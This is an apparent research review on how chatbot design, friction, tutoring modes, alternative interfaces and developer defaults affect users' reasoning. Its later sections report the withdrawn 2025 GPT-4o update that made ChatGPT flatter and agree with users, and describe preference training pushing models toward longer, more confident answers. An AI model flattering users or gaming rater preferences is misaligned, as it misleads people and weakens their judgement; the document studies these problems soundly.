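People who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays when they had 10 minutes and the worst when they had 30. The overall reversal was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but not every comparison within it was. With 10 minutes, having the chatbot from the start was significantly better than getting it late, but not significantly better than having no chatbot. With 30 minutes, no single difference between essay scores was significant. The clearest harm was to memory, where people who had the chatbot throughout recalled significantly fewer documents than those who never had it.

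Comparing early and late access is useful because both groups had the chatbot for the same length of time. When given 30 minutes, each group had it for 10. The groups differed in whether they started the problem with the chatbot or without it.

Zhi and colleagues explain the reversal by anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first. On this account, the chatbot's summary gives people in a hurry something to write, but it also determines which documents and arguments they consider, so extra time helps them little. Consistent with this, having 30 minutes instead of 10 raised essay scores by 3.91 points with late access to the chatbot and 3.01 with no access, but by only 1.22 with continuous access. With early access, the extra time did not raise scores significantly. People who began by working alone used the extra time to find about two more arguments that the chatbot hadn't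 given them. Those who had the chatbot from the start found almost none, and they looked at fewer documents while writing.

Most people who had the chatbot from the start used it mainly to summarise the documents or clarify points in them, not to write the essay. If anchoring is the explanation, even these seemingly sensible uses can narrow what people go on to consider. But the study didn't vary anchoring directly, and people may instead have felt they had done enough once they had a good summary. Melumad and Yun's participants also stopped early when they had a summary.

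Late access had one advantage over no access. When given 30 minutes, both groups made about five valid arguments, but the late group's were more evenly split between the two sides. One participant had already written an essay when the chatbot became available, and used it to check the view they had formed. They asked for the pros and cons of the offer, then added that accepting would bring the city immediate financial relief.

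When people had only 10 minutes, getting access to the chatbot late was the worst arrangement. Of the people given late access, 38% made little or no use of the chatbot once it opened. An interface that makes people wait for help could therefore harm someone with a deadline.

### Six chatbots designed to be harder to use

All these experiments added a step around the AI's answer. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) instead built "design frictions", constraints that deliberately slow or redirect an otherwise effortless interaction, into every turn of a chat. Each of their 24 participants wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power: one with each of six altered chatbots, one with an ordinary chatbot, and one without AI. After an interview and some arithmetic to clear their short-term memory, participants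 wrote down what they could remember of each paragraph. They then tried to recognize a sentence they had written when it was shown with three others.

| Version | Sense of ownership (1 to 5) | Recall better than with ordinary chatbot | Recognition better than with ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.00 | n/a | n/a |
| Requires a 20-word prompt; reply about half as long as the prompt | 3.92 | Yes | No |
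| Requires the user's own draft answer first | 3.04 | No | No |
| Shows the reply only while the user holds down four keys | 3.00 | Yes | No |
| Shows the reply for 15 seconds at a time | 3.21 | Yes | No |
| Replies with one sentence per turn | 3.38 | Yes | Yes |
| Replies only with questions | 4.25 | Yes | Yes |
| No AI | 4.71 | Yes | No |

All six altered chatbots increased people's workload, the time they took and their sense that the writing was their own. The version that only asked questions did best overall. People recalled about 78% of what they wrote with it, compared with 38% with the ordinary chatbot. The version limited to one sentence per turn also improved both kinds of memory. Its users often built a paragraph by asking for a thesis, then a claim, then evidence, and averaged six turns instead of two.

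The version that required a draft first is the closest to what Buçinca's team tried, and its result is disappointing. People contributed their own ideas, and many said in interviews that this made the writing feel like theirs. But the chatbot then gave feedback and built on the draft, often in prose they could use unchanged. Chen and Gero suggest that contributing an idea at the start doesn't ensure that people read or think about the chatbot's response. The question-only and one-sentence versions never supplied a finished paragraph, so people had to keep writing.

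These memory tests measured how well people remembered their own paragraphs, not how well they understood nuclear power. People remember a sentence better after composing it than after pasting it. On average, people who wrote without AI finished faster, felt more ownership and recalled more than those who used any of the six chatbots. The study didn't rate the quality of the paragraphs, so the altered chatbots may have improved it, but the results don't show that these chatbots were worth the extra effort.

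### Assistants that ask questions

Questions did well in Chen and Gero's study, and an earlier experiment suggests they can improve judgement as well as memory. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry and colleagues had 204 people judge whether statements on divisive topics were logically sound. When the AI turned its explanation into a question, people were better at spotting flawed reasoning than when it explained the flaw outright or gave no feedback. The AI was always right, so the experiment didn't test whether a question from a mistaken AI would make people less likely to believe the mistake or just lead them to it less directly.

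The most important evidence for assistants that hold back the answer comes from schools. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practise maths with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, with a tutor that ran on the same model but was instructed to give hints instead of answers, or without AI. During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the tutor largely avoided this drop.

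The tutor's 127% gain in practice didn't carry over into a clear gain on the exam, which students took without AI. The two versions also differed in more than their use of hints. The tutor's instructions contained the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, so it had better information and also revealed less.

Companies now offer similar optional modes, including ChatGPT's study mode and Guided Learning in Google's Gemini. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial of Guided Learning in 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 students enrolled. For eight weeks, some classrooms used it in half of their weekly lessons, while the others carried on as usual. Schools can use the results to decide whether to adopt the tool, but because no classroom used an ordinary chatbot, the trial can't separate the effect of guiding questions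 from the effect of having a chatbot at all.

Two other designs come closer to that. In an experiment at the University of Nottingham, also described in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 572 students studied Esperanto with only a web browser, with ChatGPT, or with ChatGPT and brief written advice on using it to learn. This tests advice, which students can ignore, whereas a study mode changes what the assistant does. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes a classroom experiment in which students drafted an essay alone, then revised it with one of two chatbots in the same interface. One chatbot diagnosed weaknesses in the student's argument and asked critical questions about them, while the other was a general educational chatbot with a single tutoring instruction. Because both groups write first and see the same screen, this design can isolate the effect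 of the assistant's questions.

### Annoyance and workarounds

People will put up with effort if it helps with what they are trying to do. One of Chen and Gero's participants found the question-only chatbot "pretty helpful" because it suggested directions to think about. Another had already decided what to argue and wanted supporting facts, so more questions got in the way. The version that required long prompts drew some of the sharpest complaints. One participant said that having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words" was "not a good trade-off".

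Some people stopped cooperating. One padded prompts with strings of repeated letters to reach 20 words, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. With the chatbots that restricted access to the reply, holding down four keys or watching a timer took attention away from the writing. Some people asked for shorter replies that they could take in before the text disappeared, and one gave up on the reply and wrote the paragraph alone. Giving up on the reply counts as success if the aim is to discourage people from using AI, but not if the aim is to help them think about what the AI tells them.

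All this happened in an hour-long session that people were paid to attend. At home, they could switch to another chatbot. Many of Chen and Gero's participants wanted an assistant that could switch between asking questions and helping directly, or friction that they could turn on and off. That would reduce the annoyance, but the people most inclined to accept answers unchecked may be the least likely to turn the friction on.

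### Who benefits most

Psychologists use the term "need for cognition" for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing functions would mostly help people who already enjoy it, so they split participants in half based on their answers to a short questionnaire.

| AI wrong | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing design |
|---|---|---|
| High need for cognition: fully correct | 2% | 11% |
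| Low need for cognition: fully correct | 3% | 6% |
| High need for cognition: right ingredient removed | 8% | 29% |
| Low need for cognition: right ingredient removed | 9% | 26% |

Only the people who enjoy thinking improved significantly on fully correct answers, but both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove. A significant result in one group and not the other is also weak evidence that the groups differ. The forcing designs may have given more help to people who enjoy thinking, but they clearly helped the others too.

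Oddly, people who enjoy thinking liked the forcing designs less than the simple ones. The others liked both about equally. Buçinca and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that people who enjoy thinking less might accept stricter forcing designs and gain more from them.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. This suggests that the people who most need a reflection step see little reason to use one, and may skip it if it is optional.

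### When the AI is more accurate than the user

Most of these experiments, like those on hedging, used an AI that was wrong unusually often, which makes forcing functions look more useful than they would be in practice.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people solved 71.0% of the puzzles when the chatbot was right, 31.5% when it was wrong and 45.8% without it. If they behaved the same way regardless of the chatbot's accuracy, having one would help them as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would solve about 69% of the puzzles, while someone who copied every answer would solve 95%. Most of that shortfall would come from people not opening the chat rather than from deferring to it. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best thing to do.

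A similar estimate is possible for Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs, which raised the share of correct choices from 8% to 27% when the AI was wrong and seem to have lowered it from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. At those rates, the designs would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. If it was right 95% of the time, people would make about four fewer correct choices in every hundred. The break-even point could be a good deal higher, because the small loss when the AI was right is uncertain. Even so, making people hesitate over every answer becomes harder to justify by accuracy alone as assistants improve.

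But users sometimes need more than an accurate answer. A student who copies 20 correct solutions has learned very little, and a council member has to be able to defend her decision in a meeting. In those cases it makes sense to have people think first even if the assistant is always right. It may also make sense where accepting one wrong answer could do serious harm.

Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. The system would choose these cases based partly on how uncertain the AI is and partly on how inclined the person is to think things through. For example, an assistant would answer a question about a capital city immediately, but ask for the user's view before giving uncertain advice about a contract. Like coloured highlights based on a model's confidence, this approach would miss mistakes the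 model makes with high confidence.

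## Do other layouts support reasoning better than chat?

Other layouts seem to help people navigate long conversations and compare alternatives, but there is little evidence that they help people reason better. Most of the studies asked people what they liked, and the ones that measured people's decisions also changed much besides the layout. Chat does well on simple questions about data, though its advantage shrinks as the task gets more complicated.

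### The case against a scrolling transcript

Choosing from a menu is easier than typing into an empty text box, because users only have to recognize the option they want instead of recalling what they can ask for and putting it into words. *The Keyhole Effect* (Reddy, 2026) argues that graphical screens replaced typed commands in the 1980s for reasons like this, and that chat loses the advantage. The title is a term from Woods (1984) for displays that show only a small part of a large body of information, so that people lose their place.

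Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot to limit her sales figures to Europe and leave out one product. Ten messages later, both filters still apply but are no longer on the screen, so she may mistake the European figures for the whole company's. To compare two charts, she has to scroll between them and remember one while looking at the other. A dashboard would keep the charts and filters in view on one page.

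Reddy expresses the problem as a formula for overload:

O = max(0, m − v − W)

Here m is the number of items a person must track to reason correctly, v is the number visible on screen, and W is the number working memory can hold, which is about four. If a task involves eight items and the chat shows one, the user has to remember seven, an overload of three. A sidebar that kept four items in view would reduce the overload to zero. These numbers are illustrative, and Reddy presents the link between overload and errors as a hypothesis.

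Chat also makes people describe things they could point to. Reddy estimates that typing a request such as "filter for enterprise users" takes 5 to 10 seconds, while ticking a box takes half a second. Describing a pattern may also weaken a person's memory of it. In an experiment by Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), people who described a face were later worse at recognising it, though this may not hold for charts. Because chat presents explanations one after another, the first can anchor how people judge the later ones.

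Reddy thinks chat works well for saying what you want and for summing up results. But he objects to using it for the work in between, when people explore data, compare alternatives and look into details.

Reddy's most direct support is an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in which people did the same tasks with a chatbot or with menus. The chatbot took more mental effort and left people feeling less in control than the menus did. Reddy attributes this to uncertainty about what to type. But the study predates the current generation of chatbots, which can handle much more loosely worded requests.

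A statistics chatbot called StatZ is a problem for the theory. Reddy reports that it beat established statistics software on accuracy and speed, particularly for novices. He attributes this to its expert suggestions, which he says raise the "effective" value of v, but he had defined v as the number of items on the screen. A simpler explanation seems to be that the chatbot lowered m by doing some of the work, which left users with less to keep track of. If so, overload depends on more than the screen, and chat will overload people less as models take over more of the task.

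### Chatbots and dashboards in a factory

In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) had 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries use either a chatbot running on GPT-4o or a dashboard with the same simulated factory data. Everyone did three increasingly difficult tasks. The first was to find the day with the lowest consumption, and the other two required combining more information. The table gives the estimated averages.

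| Task | Accuracy, chatbot | Accuracy, dashboard | Time, chatbot | Time, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 86% | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Medium | 87% | 83% | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Hard | 47% | 50% | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

On the easy task, the chatbot was significantly faster than the dashboard. It was also more accurate, but that difference was significant only in the main analysis, not in a supplementary one. On the hard task, the dashboard was slightly faster and slightly more accurate, though either difference could be due to chance. The change in the two interfaces' relative performance between the easy and hard tasks was significant for both accuracy and time.

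Managers also reported less mental workload with the chatbot, which contradicts the simple argument against chat. The difference on the hard task was less than half as large as on the easy one. It was still significant in Figliè and colleagues' estimates, although they write that it disappeared as tasks became more complex. However, workload rose more steeply with the chatbot as the tasks got harder, which fits Reddy's account.

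Practice could also explain that pattern. The tasks always came in the same order, so people had already used the dashboard twice when they reached the hard task, and a dashboard takes longer to learn than a text box. The scores on the harder tasks are also less reliable, because the researchers marked answers against fixed solutions even though other answers might have been reasonable.

Being able to paste in the task may have made the chatbot look better than it would at work. Of its 64 users, 29 copied some of the task's wording into the chat, and they finished about 59 seconds faster on average than those who didn't. Managers don't usually have a written description of their problem to paste, and Bean and colleagues' medical study showed that people can leave out important details when they have to describe a problem themselves.

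The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the layout, because only the chatbot group had a language model to search and compare the data. To isolate it, researchers would have to give both groups the same model and show the model's results to one group in a chat and to the other on a dashboard.

Managers found the chatbot easier, but they were no more willing than dashboard users to act on its answers alone (p = 0.438). They were more willing than dashboard users to rely on the answers after checking them with another analytical tool (p = 0.009). The managers only stated their intentions and didn't have to act on them.

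*Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller study by the same team. Its 20 participants, most of them computer science students, used both a chatbot and a graphical interface. Workload was lower with the chatbot on all four tasks, but significantly so only on the first. Participants were significantly faster with the chatbot on two tasks and more accurate on one, with no clear difference on the rest.

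| When would you choose each? | Chatbot | Dashboard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed is important | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| I need a direct answer | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| The task is complex | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| I need to be confident | 0 | 18 | 2 |

People trusted the dashboard when it mattered because they could see the underlying figures. With the chatbot, some repeated a question to see if the answer would change. One participant thought a dashboard was better when you don't yet know what to ask, which fits the recognition argument. But several people got lost in the dashboard, including one who zoomed in on a machine and couldn't get back. Dashboard users weren't clearly more accurate in either study, so seeing the data may have made people feel more secure without making them right more often.

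### Conversations that branch

Some designers keep the chat but change how it stores the conversation. CanvasConvo, the system tested in *Conversations in Space*, shows the same conversation as an ordinary chat and as a map, where each message is a box connected by lines to the messages before and after it. The user can branch from any message, copying the conversation up to that point and continuing it separately. She can plan a holiday by train in one branch and by car in another, then zoom out to see both or click on a timeline to return to an earlier message.

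Starting a branch before a mistake also keeps the mistake out of the history the model reads, but the study didn't measure whether this improved the answers.

The researchers gave CanvasConvo to 24 people for five days. They did one set task and otherwise used it for their own work, such as programming and planning. Participants created 79 branches, or about three each, but the set task encouraged branching, so they might have made fewer without it. The chat accounted for 47% of recorded interactions and the canvas for 28%. People mostly wrote in the chat and turned to the canvas to find something or get an overview.

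Nearly everyone (96%) said it was easy to revisit earlier parts of a conversation in CanvasConvo, and 91% said the system helped them keep track of ideas. But one person kept scrolling out of habit and never used the canvas. Another said, "I didn't know what the branch knows and what it doesn't know." This confusion is serious because a user who thinks the model has seen a fact from another branch may not repeat it. People also wanted a way to merge branches, because they could explore alternatives in CanvasConvo but had to combine the results themselves.

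The participants were experienced users of language models, and no group used a plain chat for comparison. Their ratings suggest that the map makes a long conversation easier to navigate, but are not evidence that anyone reached better conclusions.

*ChatGraPhT* (Kimm and Tan, 2025) describes a system that lets users merge branches of a conversation. Prompts and replies appear as linked boxes on a canvas, and users can connect replies from different branches to one new prompt. If a user edits an early message, the system updates everything that followed from it. One AI agent answers the user's prompts. Another reviews the whole graph, suggests themes, connections or questions, and can add a prompt of its own.

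Only Kimm and Tan have tried the design, so their findings show what it can do but little about how other people would use it. When one of them asked how to improve "my design practice", the system noted that it would treat this as a general request. He realized he hadn't explained what he meant and rewrote the question. Later he explored useful user feedback and transparency in separate branches, and the reviewing agent suggested a question that connected them. At other times the agent's comments were too frequent or too generic. Large graphs also became unwieldy, and one with a hundred boxes may be as hard to take in as a long transcript.

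### Reasoning split into parts

*Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) divides the AI's reasoning into steps, and the user can correct each one before the system generates the next. Most chatbots instead give a finished answer, perhaps with a reasoning trace above it. The steps are based on a framework for teaching critical thinking. The system first states its interpretation of the user's goal. It then sets out the key questions, assumptions, points of view and concepts, compares the options in a table, and lists its conclusions and their likely consequences.

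Suppose a student uploads a long report on the job market and asks which field to specialise in. One assumption is that he can learn the necessary technical skills quickly. The system finds a passage in the report that weakly contradicts this, so it switches the assumption off and links to the passage. He reads it, decides his situation is different, and switches the assumption back on. He can also move a slider in the comparison table to give salary more weight than job security, which changes the ranking.

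Ordinary reasoning traces are often long, and users can't edit them. This layout addresses both problems. The links also make checking easier, and in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, people overrelied on the AI less when checking was easier. But the same AI that writes the reasoning also grades it and classifies the evidence. If it wrongly switches off a sound assumption, a user who accepts the default will carry the mistake into every later step.

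Thirteen people each made one document-based decision with Criticality and another with ChatGPT 5 Pro, and wrote a justification for each. Raters who didn't know which system had been used scored the justifications written with Criticality higher. This is stronger evidence than users' preferences because the raters judged what people produced. But the group was very small, and the systems differed in their prompts, evidence links and feedback as well as their layout. Criticality also ends by writing a summary of the recommendation and the reasons for it, so some of the quality the raters saw may have come from the system. We can't tell from this result how many factual errors people would catch.

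Another way to structure the exchange is to have the AI examine the user's reasoning. *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested this with people predicting house prices. The system pointed out possible flaws in each person's argument by analysing how changes to the facts would affect their decision. People over-relied on the AI less than with conventional decision support, but the task took more mental effort. Cognitive forcing functions have the same trade-off, which suggests that reducing effort is the wrong goal for a layout when the user needs to think.

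### Pages built for each question

Generative interfaces differ most from chat. The model answers a request by building an interactive page or tool. For example, someone who asks how to learn the piano might get a practice tool with feedback instead of several paragraphs of advice.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues built such a system at Stanford (*Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, 2025). It turns a request into a list of requirements, plans how the page should respond to each click, and writes the code. It then scores several versions against criteria it generates for that request and improves the best one, for up to five rounds. This can take several minutes.

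The researchers had Claude 3.7 write 100 test requests and recruited 428 people to compare the generated pages with chat replies. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the result. In another test, 76 people compared the two formats on 380 requests of their own.

| Comparison | Preferred the page | Tie | Preferred the chat reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test requests, chat reply from Claude 3.7 | 84% | 4% | 12% |
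| Test requests, chat reply from GPT-4o | 69% | 1% | 30% |
| People's own requests | 51% | 8% | 41% |

The lead over chat was much smaller when people brought their own requests, which better reflect everyday use. The comparison with Claude may also have been unfair to chat. The researchers removed the separate documents and interactive items that came with about a quarter of Claude's replies, so some of the remaining text may have looked incomplete.

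Judges preferred the generated page for 94% of requests about data analysis but only 50% of those about advanced AI and machine learning, where a written explanation often worked just as well. Some people found a page too complicated for a simple how-to question.

According to Reddy, Google also reported that people who evaluated its system (Leviathan and Valevski, 2025) preferred the generated pages to ordinary formatted text.

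The Stanford comparison measured which version people preferred, not how well they understood the content. The generated pages had their biggest lead over GPT-4o's chat responses on appearance, where they won 80% of comparisons to chat's 13%. On how clearly they presented information, they won 54% to 38%. Some judges also mistook good design for good advice. On a question about market research, one said the page offered "the more sound advice", while many others agreed that both versions answered the question reasonably well. Chen and colleagues warn that a polished page could make users overconfident in false information. That warning is worth taking seriously because Buçinca and colleagues found that people tended to handle the AI's mistakes best with the designs they liked least.

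A useful experiment would put the same facts and planted errors into a generated page and a chat reply. Researchers could count the errors people caught in each, then test a week later what they remembered without looking at either version.

An interactive layout could help or hinder reasoning compared with chat. If a model builds a mortgage calculator with sliders, the user can see at once how the monthly payment changes when interest rates rise by two points, which a paragraph with one monthly figure doesn't show. But if the model uses the wrong formula, every figure will be wrong, and the user may have no written steps to check.

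## How do developers set these defaults, and what pulls on the choice?

A chatbot's defaults come partly from rules its developer writes and partly from which answers people preferred when they compared them during training. The two can conflict, because people tend to prefer longer, better formatted and more confident answers even when those answers are no more accurate. In its current guidelines, OpenAI asks its models to support users' own thinking but leaves most matters of style to users' preferences. Developers and critics disagree about whether a default should ever make adults stop and think when they asked only for an answer.

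### Where a default comes from

A developer can set the same default in several places, some of which are much easier to change than others.

| Source of the default | Example | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Raters' liking for detail makes replies longer | Train the model again |
| Written guidelines | OpenAI's 2025 rule that simple factual questions get shorter answers | Rewrite the rule, then train the model to follow it |
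| System prompt | Anthropic's 100-word limit on Claude Code's final responses | Edit the text |
| Product setting | More or fewer headers and lists in ChatGPT | The user changes it |
| Interface code | Whether a reply streams or appears all at once | Change the software |

A system prompt is text that the application sends to the model before the user's first message, usually without showing the user. Anthropic could remove its 100-word limit quickly because it was only an instruction in the system prompt. A habit from training is harder to remove, and an instruction may only partly suppress it.

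Written guidelines mostly take effect through training, so a new rule doesn't immediately change how a product behaves. OpenAI acknowledges in its guidelines that its models "do not yet fully reflect" them.

### What happened to OpenAI's guidance on length

OpenAI calls its guidelines the Model Spec. Mowshowitz records in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that the first version, from May 2024, included the default "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". OpenAI was more specific in the October 2025 version. It told the model to give longer answers for complicated topics, step-by-step advice and subjects that needed nuance, and shorter ones for simple factual questions and casual chat. The model should give a direct answer first, then, where appropriate, the reasons for it and the alternatives considered.

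That guidance was in a section called "Use appropriate style", which OpenAI removed when it reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026. The new version has five main values, which ask models to follow what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, support people's agency, and care about them. OpenAI retired most of its detailed style rules and wants style to adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Little of the earlier guidance on length seems to have survived.

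日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a comparison of the August and October 2026 versions of the Model Spec, reports that OpenAI deliberately left many details of style, personality and interaction for users' preferences to determine. But a new user hasn't expressed any preferences yet, so the length of the first answer she gets will depend largely on the model's training and the system prompt. This makes biases in training more important.

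The changes on other subjects were smaller.

| Subject | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Look things up, hedge or decline when not confident enough, especially when stakes are high | Be truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about |
| Questions to the user | Ask clarifying questions in live conversation, but not when software will read the output | Ask or state the assumption when something is unclear, sensitive or costly |
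| The user's own thinking | Take account of the user's long-term goals | Also strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves |

The new principle on human agency is the most directly relevant to deliberation. If a request conflicts with a user's stated goal of building a skill, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let her choose between handing over the task and working on it together. For example, if someone learning Spanish asks for a translation of an email, the model could offer to translate it or to correct her own attempt, but it shouldn't lecture her.

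This principle applies when users have said what they want to learn. If a student pastes in her homework without mentioning such an aim, there is much less reason for the model to offer anything but the solution. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related criticism in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He thinks many of the new examples have answers too obvious to show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

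### What Anthropic and Google publish

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, a long document about the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic describes it as the final authority on its vision for Claude and says it plays a crucial role in training, though Claude's behaviour may fall short of the document.

The January 2026 version says Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence. It treats relying on Claude for work people can't do themselves as acceptable if they would endorse that reliance on reflection. For example, someone who asks for help with code may or may not want to learn programming. The document also says that on long tasks Claude carries out alone, it should look for ways to ask a person questions without stopping all work while it waits.

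The two companies' guidance on independence is similar, but Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement. OpenAI ties its rule to an aim the user has stated, whereas Claude may have to infer what a person would endorse. Inferring this could help a student who never mentioned wanting to learn, but it also gives Claude more chances to guess wrong.

Anthropic also has more specific guidelines outside the constitution. In an article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany objects that the constitution gives only a few broad examples of these guidelines and little information about how Anthropic uses the document in training. An outsider therefore can't tell from the constitution alone why Claude's answers are as long as they are.

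Google's published policy guidelines for its Gemini app have mainly concerned harmful outputs to avoid, such as dangerous instructions and harassment, so they are much less useful for comparing how the companies want their models to handle length or reflection. Google's approach to users' own thinking is clearest in a product, the Guided Learning mode.

### How raters' preferences become habits

In the standard form of preference training, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a second program that predicts which answers people will prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

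The reward model gives each answer a score, r. Under the usual assumption, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If raters choose the longer of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time, the reward model will learn to score the longer one about 0.41 higher. Raters may not know they have this preference. The reward model can learn it by giving higher scores to text with features that long answers share, without representing length itself.

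The last step can turn this mild preference into a strong habit. Developers usually limit how far training moves the chatbot from its starting behaviour, with a penalty whose strength is written β. In the theoretical optimum, training multiplies the odds of giving the longer answer instead of the shorter one by:

e^((r_long − r_short) ÷ β)

If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer at first and β is 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1. The chatbot would then choose the longer answer about 98% of the time, although raters preferred it only 60% of the time. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, and developers can penalise length directly, so actual chatbots needn't favour longer answers this strongly. But training can still turn a small bias among raters into a much larger one in the chatbot.

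*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) examined preference training on three datasets and found that most of the rise in reward came from longer answers. When the researchers replaced the reward model with a score based only on length, training still produced most of the improvement of ordinary preference training. Some of that improvement may have been real, since longer answers can contain more useful information, but a score based only on length rewards padding just as much.

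Preference ratings can also make a model sound more confident. *Relying on the Unreliable*, which showed how strongly phrases such as "I'm certain" affect reliance, also found that raters in preference datasets were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. Training on such ratings would make a model less likely to express doubt, even when the doubt is justified.

### Correcting a leaderboard for style

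Public leaderboards add to this pressure because companies want to rank highly on them. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In August 2024, the site's researchers introduced a correction for style. They estimated each model's strength together with the effects of differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages:

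Chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(strength_A − strength_B + style effects))

Length had by far the largest effect of the four. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The votes were the same, so some of the smaller models' apparent strength had come from how their answers were presented.

A correction like this can also go too far. If good models write longer answers because they include relevant facts, adjusting for length removes some of the credit they deserve. The researchers had votes on whatever answers the models gave, not an experiment that varied style while keeping the content fixed.

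The problem remains when AI replaces human raters. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told a GPT-4 model to be verbose or concise, then had the same model judge those answers against its standard ones. The verbose answers won 64.3% of comparisons and the concise ones won 22.9%. A statistical adjustment for length narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

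Most of this evidence concerns models that have since been replaced, and companies rarely release the reward models behind their current products. The evidence from 2026 is less direct. Votes on the French site compar:IA still depended on presentation, since the same text won far more often when it streamed. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that training models to act as assistants made the models' confidence less accurate, though they didn't isolate the raters' effect. So human preferences remain an unreliable guide to quality, but it is unknown how much they still lengthen the newest models' answers.

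### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering and more likely to agree with users, including when they expressed doubts or anger it should have questioned. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User ratings can favour agreement because people often like to hear that they are right.

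Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release was specifically for flattery, and it released the update because the other results were good.

This case concerns agreement rather than length, and OpenAI couldn't say exactly how much each change contributed. Still, it shows that testing with real users doesn't protect their judgement if the test measures only whether they like the answers. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to stop a launch even when the numbers looked good, and that it would let some users volunteer to try models early.

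The 2026 Model Spec keeps a relatively strong default against this kind of flattery. Users can ask the model to argue one side, but it shouldn't take a side just to tell them what they want to hear. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) connects this rule with growing criticism of chatbots that flatter people.

### Whose choice is it?

People who want defaults to protect users' judgement can point out that what satisfies users often doesn't help them judge well. In a study by Kim and colleagues, phrases like "I'm not sure" made participants more accurate but less willing to use the system again. A company that adopted such phrases might lose customers to a rival whose system sounds more confident. On this view, a company that lets users' ratings set the defaults is also deciding how users will think, and probably deciding badly.

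Developers have to decide how long the first answer will be and whether it comes before or after a question to the user, and no option is neutral. People often leave settings as they find them, so these defaults affect many users who have never thought about them.

The opposing argument is that an adult who asks for an answer has already made a choice. She may be in a hurry, know the subject well, or not care enough about it to want to learn more. A developer whose assistant makes her reflect first is putting its own idea of a good use of her time above hers. This is paternalism (interfering with people's choices for their own good), and it would affect hundreds of millions of people who never agreed to it.

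OpenAI makes a broader version of this argument in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026). It says that if its models followed instructions only when the instructions fit the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It would rather have the models follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from the company, developers and users.

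This also explains why OpenAI gives each rule in the Spec a level of authority. No instruction in a conversation can override rules at the highest level, while context alone can be enough to set aside a rule at the lowest level, "Guideline". According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI wants to keep as many rules as possible at that lowest level, to give users the most freedom and avoid being overprotective. OpenAI applies extra protections to users aged 13 to 17, for whom the argument from adult autonomy is weaker.

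But OpenAI doesn't want its models simply to carry out every request as quickly as possible. The new Spec gives the example of an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model can raise that possibility, but it shouldn't act on its prediction of what she would eventually decide as if she had already decided it. According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, privately deciding what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". He summarises the position as warning people about a bad idea and then letting them go through with it.

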